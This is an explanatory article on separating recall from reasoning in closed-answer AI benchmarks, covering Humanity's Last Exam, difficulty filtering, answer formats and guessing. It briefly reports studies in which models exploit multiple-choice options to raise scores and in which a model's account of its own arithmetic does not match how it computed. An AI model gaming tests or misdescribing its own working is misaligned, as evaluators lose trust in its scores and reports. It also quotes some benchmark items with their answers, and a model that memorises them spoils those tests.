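# Separating recall from reasoning in closed-answer AI evaluations

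## What is the difference between recalling an answer and reasoning to it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consist of closed-answer questions. Each question has one accepted answer, which the model picks from a list or writes in a few words, so a person or a program can mark it without judging an argument. Developers publish the share of correct answers, often as evidence that a model reasons well. But a correct answer gets the same mark whether the model learned it in training, worked it out, or did some of both.

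### Marking a closed answer

Closed answers are popular largely because they are easy to mark. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, meaning the response had to be the same as the accepted answer, and 40.7% used no other method.

Multiple choice is the simplest case. The accepted answer appears among plausible wrong options, called distractors, and the marker only has to compare letters. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) gives the example "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?", with fuel, energy, matter and electricity as the options. Without the options, the question calls for a constructed response, which the test taker writes. This is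 harder to mark because "energy" and "they are kinds of energy" are both right, but only the first matches the key exactly. In mathematics, a program can often use rules to recognise equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2.

When answers are in ordinary language, evaluators can give a second model the question, the response and the reference answer, and have it decide whether the response means the same as the reference. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this method on hard mathematics problems for which a rule-based program could supply the true marks. They measured agreement with those marks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. A very small model reached 0.97 as a matcher. DeepSeek V3, a far larger model, reached 0.98 with the reference answer but only 0.72 when it had to judge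 correctness without one. Markers can now establish quite reliably whether a short answer is right, but this doesn't show how the test taker arrived at it.

### Three questions, one answer

*Recall* means producing a stored fact, definition or procedure without deriving it. *Reasoning* means combining information in intermediate steps to reach an answer that is not already stored. Testers call a question and its marking rule an *item*, and *item memorisation* is remembering an item and its answer. This differs from knowing the facts the item asks about. For example, a student who has seen last year's paper may know that the answer to question 9 is 214 but have no idea why. A language model holds what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Its *parametric knowledge* is whatever it can produce from those weights without documents or a search engine, including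 facts, procedures and any test items it has memorised.

The answer to each question in the table below is 12.

| Question | The expected route | Another route |
|---|---|---|
| What is the atomic number of magnesium? | Remember the fact. | Recite the chemical elements in order and count as far as magnesium. |
| What is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60? | Remember Euclid's procedure and carry it out: 84 − 60 = 24, then 60 − 2 × 24 = 12, and 12 divides 24 exactly. | List the divisors of both numbers and compare the lists. |
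| A lift starts on floor 0 and repeats one cycle, up five floors and then down two. On which upward trip does it first reach floor 38? | Notice that a full cycle gains three floors and that the last trip up needs no descent after it. Eleven cycles reach floor 33, and the next trip reaches 38. | Remember the recipe for the old puzzle of a snail climbing out of a well, and put in the new numbers. |

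The first question requires a stored fact, the greatest common divisor requires a stored procedure, and the lift puzzle requires a combination of steps that most people will have to put together for themselves. A marker who sees only "12" cannot tell which of these the solver used. Nor can the marker rule out item memorisation, which would produce "12" on every row without any chemistry or arithmetic. The divisor question is hard to classify even when the working is shown, because the solver recalls the plan but has to work out the remainders 24 and 12. One could fairly call this recall of a method followed by a little reasoning.

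As the right-hand column shows, whether a question needs reasoning depends on the solver as well as the question. Someone who learned the snail puzzle at school can reuse its method for the lift, while someone who did not has to work one out. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Measuring AI Reasoning* about GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. A model that has met three such problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, but after ten thousand it may only need to complete a familiar pattern. A teacher usually knows what the class has covered, but an outsider can seldom say what a given model has met before, because most developers of language models do not release their training data, as Balepur and colleagues complain.

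In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), models sometimes answered school mathematics problems correctly without any written working. They may have computed the answers internally, or recalled them because the problems were in their training data. The correct answers are equally consistent with both explanations, so deciding between them takes a further experiment, such as altering the question.

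### Memorisation, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues propose three categories instead of two. *Memorisation* is reproducing a previously seen sequence of words almost exactly, and it tends to fail when the wording changes. *Comprehension* is answering from learned associations that still work when the question is reworded, without a step-by-step search. In their example, a question asks where Sammy should go if he wants to be where the people are, and the association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option. *Reasoning* is searching through intermediate ideas until the solver finds a connection between the question and the answer.

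They make this last idea precise. From a question x the solver produces a first intermediate state s₁ = f₁(x), from that a second state s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, stopping at the first state that passes a test of being finished. The process is a search because each state helps determine which step comes next and when to stop. A calculation that follows a fixed plan is not a search, however long it is. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, making one pass through a fixed number of layers for each piece. It cannot lengthen that pass for a harder problem, but it can write out intermediate results and read them back. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want evaluators to examine the written working as well as the answer.

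The scheme's middle category, comprehension, is useful because much of what models do seems to be neither recitation nor derivation, but the borders between the categories are unclear. One example of memorisation is the question of who first landed a double backflip on a dirt bike. A model that knows it was Travis Pastrana will very likely say so however the question is phrased, which meets the stated definition of comprehension. ReClor, a collection of questions about the logic of short arguments, is listed under both comprehension and reasoning. The main text counts the art history in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, as comprehension, but the appendix classes a riddle from the exam as memorisation. The riddle asks which man looks like a porcupine in all his pictures (Saint Sebastian, whom painters show full of arrows). A solver who had never heard the joke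 could work out the answer by asking what might make a man look like a porcupine, which is surely a small piece of reasoning.

The upper border, between comprehension and reasoning, is also unclear. Asking whether "Wayne Rooney beat the buzzer" is plausible counts as a comprehension question, although the obvious way to answer it is to combine the facts that Rooney plays football and that the buzzer belongs to basketball. The reasoning examples include a problem about remoras clinging to a dolphin, in which the solver subtracts a quarter, converts inches to feet and calculates a percentage. Anyone used to such problems can do this by a fixed plan, which the definition of reasoning excludes. These discrepancies seem to result from sorting questions by a property that depends on who is answering, rather than from careless mistakes.

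### Inside the model, the two mix

One might hope to settle such cases by looking at what happens inside a model. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have tried. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have stored "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair, or it could have gone from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers found internal activity that stood for Texas, suppressed it, and put in its place the activity that stands for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". A purely stored pair would not respond to the swap in this way, so the intermediate step was real. But they also found a direct shortcut running beside it. Recall and reasoning contributed to one and the same word.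 (All this took place within a single pass through the layers, so it is reasoning if intermediate steps suffice and falls short if, with Nwadike and colleagues, one demands an open-ended search.)

The model also mixed recall with computation when adding. For 36 + 59, it estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and looked up the final digit along another, in what is effectively a memorised table where 6 and 9 give 5. It then combined the two results into 95. When asked about its method, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, so a model's own account of its working is weak evidence of how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Their cases show that such mixtures exist, but not how common they are.

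Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, ranked the components of a model's weights by how sharply the model's errors grow, on average over many texts, when a component is disturbed. Components used for many kinds of text score high, and those used for only a few texts score low. The researchers then removed low-scoring components from OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, and compared its accuracy before and after.

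After the edit, the model's ability to recite training text fell to between 3% and 16% of its former level, while its logical reasoning stayed at 95–106%. Its scores were 93–99% of their former level on questions with the source text supplied, 74–86% on factual questions it had to answer from knowledge stored in its weights, and 66–74% on mathematics heavy in arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original and found 20, 80 and 160 sheep in three cities, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that the model had memorised its arithmetic, since exact calculation might instead rely on narrowly used weights. Still, a mathematics score from this model reflects more than one ability. They suggest thinking of recall and reasoning as a continuum, since a fact such as the capital of France is a memory that works in any phrasing,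 and a logical inference may rest on rules remembered from training.

Hard questions tend to call for both recall and reasoning. Another item from Humanity's Last Exam, which Nwadike and colleagues reproduce, concerns a program that sorts data points into classes by comparing them with labelled reference points. The task is to find how many reference points the program needs, in a space of D dimensions, to classify the centre of every class correctly. The answer is D + 1, whatever the number of classes. Finding it requires both knowing that D + 1 distance measurements fix a position in D dimensions, as in satellite navigation, and noticing that the labels amount to distance measurements.

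Memory can also affect reasoning without supplying the answer. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether familiarity with a text biases a model's reasoning about it, found that direct recall of facts is not the main effect of memory in recent models.

### What a mixed score measures

Whether the difference between recall and reasoning matters depends on what the test is for. A *construct* is the ability that a test is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that a construct can't be observed directly, as a person's height can, so testers have to infer it from answers. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* define *validity* as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores. By this definition,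 a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use can be valid, but the test itself can't. In one example from the *Standards*, a test is supposed to assess mathematical reasoning, so someone has to find out whether the test takers reason or follow a standard algorithm that happens to work on those items. The *Standards* also allow for constructs that concern only whether the test taker solved the problem. A company that wants correct answers to familiar questions may not care how a model gets them, but a company that expects new questions should.

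In 1943, the psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a related distinction in people, between fluid and crystallised intelligence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes fluid ability as the capacity to deal with new problems without relying on earlier learning, and crystallised ability as the knowledge and skill gained from learning and experience. These correspond only loosely to reasoning and recall. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the distinction to neural networks and treats a general method for clock-style addition, which a network learned in training, as crystallised. Using such a method on new numbers involves intermediate steps, so crystallised ability includes some reasoning as defined above. Cattell's terms also describe abilities that psychologists infer from many tests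 taken together, and they do not classify single questions.

A score that mixes recall and reasoning can mislead. Suppose that every question on a test requires one stored fact and one derivation, and that success at one is independent of success at the other. The expected score is then the product of the two success rates. A model that recalls the facts 90% of the time and completes the derivation 60% of the time will score 54%. A model with those rates reversed will get the same score, and a reader would wrongly treat the two as equals. A third model, with a rate of 60% on both, will score 36%. If its developers train it on more text and its recall rises to 90%, its score will rise to 54%. If the test has "reasoning" in its title, people will naturally report that reasoning has improved by half, although only recall has improved. If the same model has also memorised the answers to a fifth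 of the questions, it will score about 63% with no further gain in either ability.

A low score can also mislead, because a model may reason competently but lack a few technical terms. Bean and colleagues recommend that when a benchmark requires knowledge it is not meant to measure, its makers first test the model on that knowledge directly, then adjust the scores so that missing facts do not count as failures of reasoning.

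## Do checkable answers favour questions about facts?

How much a test score reflects recall depends first on which questions people write. One simple argument is that the need for checkable answers alone leads people to write more questions about facts.

A closed-answer item needs one answer, short enough to compare with a key, that no competent person disputes. This excludes explanations, because a good one is long and can take many forms; judgements, such as whether a court decided a case well, because experts disagree about them; and open problems, because nobody can write the key. These exclusions remove a good deal. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. The exclusions leave facts and computations with a definite result, and questions about facts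 take less work to write. A specialist in medieval coins can write a question about the weight of a rare penny in minutes and look up the key, whereas the writer of an original calculation has to devise it, solve it and check the solution. An obscure fact is also hard to guess. On this argument, a closed-answer test will tend to fill up with obscure facts.

This conclusion has weaker and stronger versions. The weakest is that the format permits recall questions, which a single trivia question is enough to show. The strongest is that the format forces them, so that nothing else can meet the rules. That is false if even one closed question has to be worked out. The version in between is that the format encourages recall questions, so that a closed-answer test contains more of them than the same writers would otherwise have produced. This is much harder to establish, because it concerns how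 many questions of each kind people write and why.

The argument is weakest where it excludes explanations. An item's answer can't be an explanation, but the solver may still need a long chain of explanation to reach that answer.

### How Humanity's Last Exam got its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a good test case because its makers published their rules. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it after leading models had scored above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, supplied its 2,500 questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Of these, 24% are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short written answer. About 14% include an image.

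Submitted questions had to be precise, unambiguous and solvable, with an answer that specialists would accept. The organisers prohibited open-ended questions and subjective interpretations, much as the argument predicts. Contributors also had to submit a detailed solution to each question, which helped reviewers check the answer key. A model taking the test also writes out its reasoning, but the marker looks only at the final answer.

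The rules also required that a simple search should not find the answer. According to Phan and colleagues, this ensures that models can't rely on memorisation or simple retrieval. That seems too strong. A fact that takes a day in a library to find is still a fact, and a model that met it in training can recall it. In effect the search rule removes well-known facts and leaves the obscure ones, and the same set of rules lists precise historical details, trivia and local customs among the acceptable topics. One published sample asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail muscles. Someone who has read the right anatomical description will know, and hardly anyone else could work it out. So the format permits recall, even with a search rule and expert reviewers. (Since the answer must be a small whole number, the question isn't particularly hard to guess either.)

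HLE was meant to test recall as well as reasoning. Scale AI describes it as a test of both depth of reasoning, for example through world-class mathematical problems, and breadth of knowledge. The *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, gives a different impression. It describes the questions as requiring genuine understanding rather than information retrieval, which is true of some questions but is a poor description of the hummingbird question.

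Other samples are harder to classify as recall or reasoning. One chemistry question shows a molecule that rearranges in three steps into a relative of endiandric acid, and asks what type of reaction each step is. A chemist can work this out by counting the electrons involved and applying the rules for such reactions. But the sequence is also a famous synthesis that many chemistry students learn in a course, so they may remember the answer. Changing the answer format would not have prevented this.

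### Long derivations with short answers

Mathematics shows most clearly that questions with checkable answers need not test recall, because a mathematician can often turn a request for a proof into a request for a number. For example, instead of asking for an explanation of how many ways dominoes can cover a strip two squares wide and *n* squares long, one can ask for the number of ways to cover a strip of length 30, which is 1,346,269.

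To find this number, a solver might look at the end of the strip. Either one upright domino covers it, leaving a strip of length *n* − 1, or two flat dominoes do, leaving a strip of length *n* − 2. If T(*n*) is the number of coverings, then T(*n*) = T(*n* − 1) + T(*n* − 2). The solver starts from T(1) = 1 and T(2) = 2 and adds 28 times to get the answer. It has seven digits, so it is hard to guess, and a program can mark it instantly.

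However, a solver can answer the converted question without the proof that the original task required. One solver could count the first few cases by hand, get 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, recognise the Fibonacci numbers and continue the pattern, which is still reasoning, without knowing why the pattern holds. Another, like the one who knew the snail puzzle, could remember that domino coverings follow the Fibonacci numbers and look up the right one.

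*FrontierMath* (Glazer, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to research mathematics. It collects hundreds of new problems from mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The answers are numbers or other mathematical objects that a program can check. The problems were unpublished, to prevent item memorisation, and the writers had to keep the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics below 1%. Hardly any question in this closed-answer test resembles trivia. A solver needs a great deal of stored knowledge, such as theorems and standard techniques, but still has to work out the answer.

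HLE contains many questions of this sort. Mathematics is its largest subject, with about 41% of the questions, followed by biology and medicine with 11% and computer science with 10%. Phan and colleagues say they emphasised mathematics to test deep reasoning. One sample question defines an unusual construction in category theory, the abstract study of mathematical structures, and asks how many objects of a certain kind it yields for two particular inputs. A solver has to know the vocabulary and then reason to the answer. CritPt supplies such questions in physics. Its research-level problems have numbers, formulas or short programs as answers, which a grading server marks automatically.

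Questions with short answers also don't have to require specialist knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that are easy for people and that we would be surprised to see a leading model fail. In one, the model is shown a photograph and has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The answer is 4, which the model could not have memorised unless it had already seen that item.

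### What a difficulty filter keeps

Before any person reviewed a question for HLE, Phan and colleagues tested it on several leading models. This screening also affects the mix of questions, and its effect is easy to mistake for an effect of the format. A question with a written answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve the questions, and in a second round organisers and reviewers chose which to accept.

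In an invented example, contributors send in 500 recall questions and 500 reasoning questions, and the filtering model correctly answers 40% of the recall questions and 80% of the reasoning questions. Keeping only the questions it gets wrong leaves 300 recall questions and 100 reasoning questions. The resulting test is three-quarters recall, although the original pool was evenly divided and every question in it had a closed answer. If the rates were reversed, the test would be three-quarters reasoning.

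| Recall questions answered | Reasoning questions answered | Recall questions left | Reasoning questions left | Recall share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 80% | 40% | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| 60% | 60% | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 90% | 98% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

The filter keeps questions that the filtering models fail, so it multiplies the ratio of recall to reasoning questions by the ratio of their failure rates. In the top row, the failure rates are 60% and 20%, so the question ratio rises from 1 to 3. The bottom row shows that the effect can be large even when the success rates are close, since a model that fails 10% of one kind and 2% of the other fails the first kind five times as often.

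Using several models can make the selection much stronger. If three models each have the failure rates in the top row and fail independently, all three will fail a recall question with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and a reasoning question with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. That leaves 108 recall questions and 4 reasoning questions. Real models learn from similar text and probably share many gaps, which weakens the effect. If all three failed exactly the same questions, 300 recall questions and 100 reasoning questions would remain, the same as with one model.

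Filtering can also keep questions whose answer key is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked as failing. If 20 such questions are added to the pool of 1,000 and no model happens to give the wrong answer in the key, their share rises from 2% of the pool to nearly 5% of the 420 questions that remain. This is one reason a filtered benchmark needs careful human review afterwards.

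HLE's filter used models from 2024, which were much weaker at long derivations than today's models. It may therefore have let through a larger share of the mathematics questions than a filter would now. If so, the 41% partly reflects what models could not do in 2024, and it isn't a direct measure of what experts prefer to write when they must give a closed answer.

A filter can't change the mix of questions if the pool holds only one kind. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes two such cases. For CritPt, a set of physics problems, the firm scores models on 40 of the 70 problems, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. It also removed questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge.

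### The two halves of HLE-Diamond

When HLE came out, scores were very low, partly because of the filter. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and o1 answered 8.0%, while o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis's ranking on the 2,158 questions without images with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%.

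HLE's makers have since cleaned and reduced the exam to HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that they divide into 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) published these results on 27 October, with each model at its highest effort setting:

| Model | All questions | Reasoning half | Knowledge half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 78% | 50% |

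Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 60%. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis ranks first on its overall index, so the October record on HLE-Diamond may have been broken.

Having separate scores is an improvement. Opus 5.5 is four points ahead of GPT-6 Astra overall, but the two are level on the reasoning half, so the whole lead comes from the knowledge half. The overall figures alone could suggest that Opus 5.5 reasons slightly better. With 500 questions in each half, the margin of error on a single score is a few percentage points, much too small to explain the twenty-point gap between Opus 5.5's halves.

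HLE-Diamond has closed answers and is evenly divided between reasoning and knowledge questions. Making it harder by keeping only the questions Opus 5.5 got wrong would leave about 110 reasoning questions and 210 knowledge questions, so nearly two-thirds would test knowledge. Filtering with GPT-6 Astra instead would leave about 110 and 250. The filter would cause this imbalance, though a critic who saw only the harder exam might well blame closed answers.

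These scores don't show that the models are worse at recalling than at reasoning, because they depend on how obscure the facts are and how hard the derivations are. There is no common scale for matching obscurity to difficulty, and a test writer could lower the knowledge score almost at will by asking about more obscure facts, such as the anatomy of rarer birds. It is safer to compare the two models on the same half than to compare one model's scores across the halves.

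Artificial Analysis reports the even split but gives no rule for deciding which half a question belongs in. A natural rule would be to sort questions by whether they mainly demand recall or reasoning, but a model could still fail a question in the reasoning half because it lacked one fact. The endiandric acid question could reasonably go in either half. To judge how reliable the labels are, someone has to examine the solutions, as researchers have done for HLE's physics questions.

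HLE-Diamond also tests a third ability, visual perception. Of its 1,000 questions, 272 include images, about twice the share in the original exam, and a model can fail these because it misreads the picture. This can happen even with strong models. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam were on questions of visual perception. Artificial Analysis also grades models that can't accept images on all 1,000 questions, giving them only the text, so their scores partly reflect the missing images.

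### Moving the cost from marking to writing

The claim that the format *encourages* recall is the best-supported part of the argument, though in a more limited form. An essay question such as "Explain why the Western Roman Empire fell" takes seconds to write, but marking the answers takes experts and a great deal of time. Closed answers take little effort to mark, but the writer has to find a question whose reasoning leads to a single agreed result, and a reviewer has to check that it does. Both tasks are usually quick for a question about a fact.

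Checkable answers favour factual questions more in some subjects than in others. Mathematicians have plenty of problems that end in a definite number. In history, reasoning usually ends in an interpretation, so a writer who needs an undisputed answer will be tempted to ask for a date, such as the year the last Western Roman emperor lost his throne. Questions outside mathematics can still test reasoning, though. One of HLE's sample questions quotes a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew and requires the solver to identify every syllable that ends in a consonant sound, according to recent research on how medieval scholars pronounced the text. The solver has to know the research and apply it to each syllable. But questions like this take more thought to write than questions about dates, so there are probably fewer of them.

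Rewards can encourage contributors to write careful questions or quick ones. HLE's organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, which gave contributors a reason to put in effort. They also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question. If a sound factual question takes half an hour to write and an original calculation takes ten hours, someone who mainly wants to be a co-author has a strong incentive to write the factual question.

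HLE can't show how strongly checkable answers encourage questions about facts, because the format was only one of several influences on the result. Its makers also wanted both knowledge and reasoning, emphasised mathematics, and filtered the questions with particular models. A cleaner test would give a group of writers the same topics and pay, require closed answers from half of them, and compare the two sets of questions. People would also have to classify each question by the thinking it requires, as auditors of benchmarks and school examinations do.

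Test makers can change the mix of questions that costs would otherwise produce. They can set quotas, as HLE-Diamond did, and pay more for the kind of question that is scarce. But a quota for reasoning questions will only work if the people filling it can recognise which questions require reasoning.

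## Does changing the answer format change what is measured?

The usual proposal for reducing recall without changing the questions is to remove the answer options and ask for a short written answer. Researchers have compared the two formats for decades with school pupils, and more recently with language models, whose scores often fall by 15 to 30 points without the options. But a large fall doesn't show that models were using the options to answer from memory, because removing them changes several things at once.

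### What school tests found

The worry that cheap test formats favour stored knowledge is older than language models. In *The Real Test Bias*, Frederiksen (1981) argued that multiple-choice tests were so economical that they had almost entirely replaced tests with constructed responses, so teachers under pressure to raise scores had little reason to teach what the tests left out. He thought the usual formats encouraged teaching the abilities associated with crystallised intelligence and discouraged teaching that might develop fluid intelligence. He returned to the subject in *American Psychologist* in 1984. He also reported that format matters for complex problem-solving tasks but makes little difference to tests of basic skills. His argument is mostly about which tests schools use and how they affect teaching. Isolating the effect of format requires keeping the questions the same.

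*On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) tested 199 eighth-grade pupils on the same mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension questions in three formats: written answers, ordinary multiple choice, and a variant in which pupils cross out every option they believe to be wrong. The study examined whether the formats measured the same ability, apart from differences in scale and random error. It rejected that equivalence only for verbal comprehension. There was no good evidence of a difference for mathematical reasoning, where one might expect answer options to distort the measurement most, although 199 pupils are too few to rule out a small difference.

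Later studies of school examinations point the same way. In *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991) tested whether the two formats in an American computer science examination measured different abilities. They used factor analysis, which infers unobserved abilities from how scores rise and fall together, and found that a single ability was the simplest adequate explanation for scores on both formats. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) compared the formats in two international surveys, PIRLS for reading and TIMSS for mathematics. Scores from each format correlated with pupils' school grades at about 0.5, and the correlations for the two formats differed by at most 0.02.

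These methods compare scores, so they don't establish that pupils think in the same way whether or not they see options. A correlation mainly reflects whether two tests put people in the same order. Luck and lapses keep even two tests of the same ability from agreeing perfectly. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests and a reliability of 1 means no random error. If two formats correlate at 0.76 and each has a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.76/0.8 = 0.95.

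Even if the corrected correlation between two formats were 1, the formats could differ in difficulty and in the thinking they require. If removing the options lowered every pupil's score by exactly 20 points, the correlation would still be perfect. Similarly, if the pupils who do their homework remember more formulas and also become better at deriving them, a test of remembered formulas and a test of derivations would rank the class almost identically. Distinguishing the two abilities would require pupils in whom they differ, such as a few who crammed the formulas the night before. Messick (1991), in *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation*, therefore required more than agreement between formats. Their scores should also relate in similar ways to other measures, including measures of abilities that the test is not supposed to capture. Recall and reasoning are hard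 to separate in language models for the same reason, since a larger model trained on more text will usually both know more and reason better.

### Guessing

The simplest effect of providing options is that a test taker can guess correctly. Suppose a model can answer a share *k* of the questions unaided and guesses at random among four options on the rest. Its expected multiple-choice score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, or 0.25 + 0.75*k*. A model that gets 60% without options should therefore get 70% with them, even if it uses them only to guess.

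This formula helps interpret three recent comparisons. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 2,576 medical examination questions with and without options, and had another model mark the written answers against the key. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, used 670 calculation problems about the atmosphere. In the table, the fourth column adds blind guessing to the score without options, and the last column shows the part of the multiple-choice score still unexplained after this adjustment.

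| Test | With options | Without options | Without options, plus blind guessing | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, mean of 12 models | 82.3% | 50.9% | 63.2% | 19 points |
| GPQA-Diamond, mean of 11 models | 66% | 51% | 63% | 3 points |
| GPQA-Diamond, best model | 91% | 77% | 83% | 8 points |
| Atmospheric calculations, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 61.9% | 71.4% | 23 points |

On GPQA-Diamond, guessing could account for nearly all of the average fall, and the remaining three points could easily be chance because the comparison covers fewer than 130 questions. On the medical questions, guessing accounts for about 12 of the 31 points, and on the atmospheric problems it accounts for even less of the fall.

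Guessing also helps weak models most, because they have to guess on more questions. This fits the results in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), where answer options raised scores on news questions by about 11 points for the strongest models and 21 for the weakest.

Guesses on multiple-choice tests can be much more accurate than chance. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, where random guessing gives 10%. It scored 83% on a revised version of TruthfulQA, a two-option test about common misconceptions. The right answers were evidently worded differently from the wrong ones in ways the model could detect. A model that sees the question could use the same clues, though it doesn't have to.

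Guessing of either kind involves neither recalling the fact nor deriving the answer. Its main effect is to make the difference between recall and reasoning scores harder to see. A model that can answer 80% of a test's reasoning questions and 60% of its recall questions unaided will score about 85% and 70% with four options if it guesses at random on the rest, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 15.

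### Working back from the options

Options can also change how a competent solver reasons. Take the question "What is the smallest prime factor of 8,051?", with 71, 79, 83 and 89 as the options. A solver can divide 8,051 by each option and find that only 83 divides it exactly. Without the options, the solver has to either try the primes in order from 2 up to 83, which is the 23rd, or notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

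In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) looked for this sort of effect in 25 models across 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered without options. The advantage was larger for reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. If blind guessing had caused the advantage, the weakest models would have gained most.

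Raman and colleagues then had each model work out an answer before seeing the options, and choose from the list without further reasoning. A model might have the right answer and still match it to the wrong letter, so the researchers gave credit if either the free answer or the later choice was correct. Even so, the three largest non-reasoning models did better when they had the options from the start. So did the Qwen3 reasoning models, by a wider margin, when their extended reasoning was switched off for the final choice. Having the options during the reasoning must have helped. Reasoning models that could think again after seeing the list did no worse when they saw it late, but they could still use the options in that further reasoning.

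Whether "exploit" is the right word depends on how the models used the list. Trying each option in the question, as with 8,051, is real reasoning about the problem, even if it isn't the derivation the test maker wanted, but spotting the odd one out is not. The late-options experiment shows that the list helped, but it doesn't distinguish between these two uses. Chandak and colleagues describe another use. Models usually try to solve a multiple-choice question directly, and if their result isn't on the list, they try again or go through the options one by one. The list then alerts them to an error, a check that someone doing the same calculation at work wouldn't have.

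Sometimes a model ignores the alarm. In Ran and colleagues' atmospheric problems, models often arrived at the same badly wrong value in both formats and, when they had options, chose the nearest one. In the clearest cases they stated that their value was not on the list and picked an option anyway. To make sure that strict marking was not to blame, the researchers accepted computed answers within 20% of the right value and corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing. They also removed problems with faulty answer keys, which affected 19 of the 67 templates behind the test. The multiple-choice scores were still 12 to 27 points higher. (The faulty keys had hurt the computed scores much more than the multiple-choice scores, because a model choosing from a list can end up on the keyed answer even when the key is wrong.)

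Choosing the nearest option may matter less on other tests. Raman and colleagues found that it explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Ran and colleagues also required models to write a program for each computed answer, which handicaps models that program badly. But on a separate set of problems, the stronger models did about as well in prose as with programs, so programming can't explain much of their gap.

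Working backward from the answer options affects the part of a score meant to reflect reasoning. Removing the options makes a calculation question a stricter test of whether the solver can complete a derivation, though the solver may still remember the method.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

Options help in a different way when a question asks for a fact. Many people who could not name the capital of Kazakhstan would recognise Astana on a list. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect in a language model by pruning it, which means deleting weights so that it needs less computing power. They selected questions in nine languages that Qwen3-8B, a small model, could answer both with and without options, and then removed half of its weights. On 39% of the Swahili questions and 12% of the English ones, the pruned model could still pick the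 answer from a list but no longer produced it without one.

The model mostly still had the facts. In these cases, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among the candidates for the next token, so a model that always picks the top candidate would miss it. A list helped because it included the right answer, not merely because it showed what an answer should look like. Accuracy was 46.9% with no list, 42.2% with a list of three wrong answers, and 75.8% when the right answer was added to that list.

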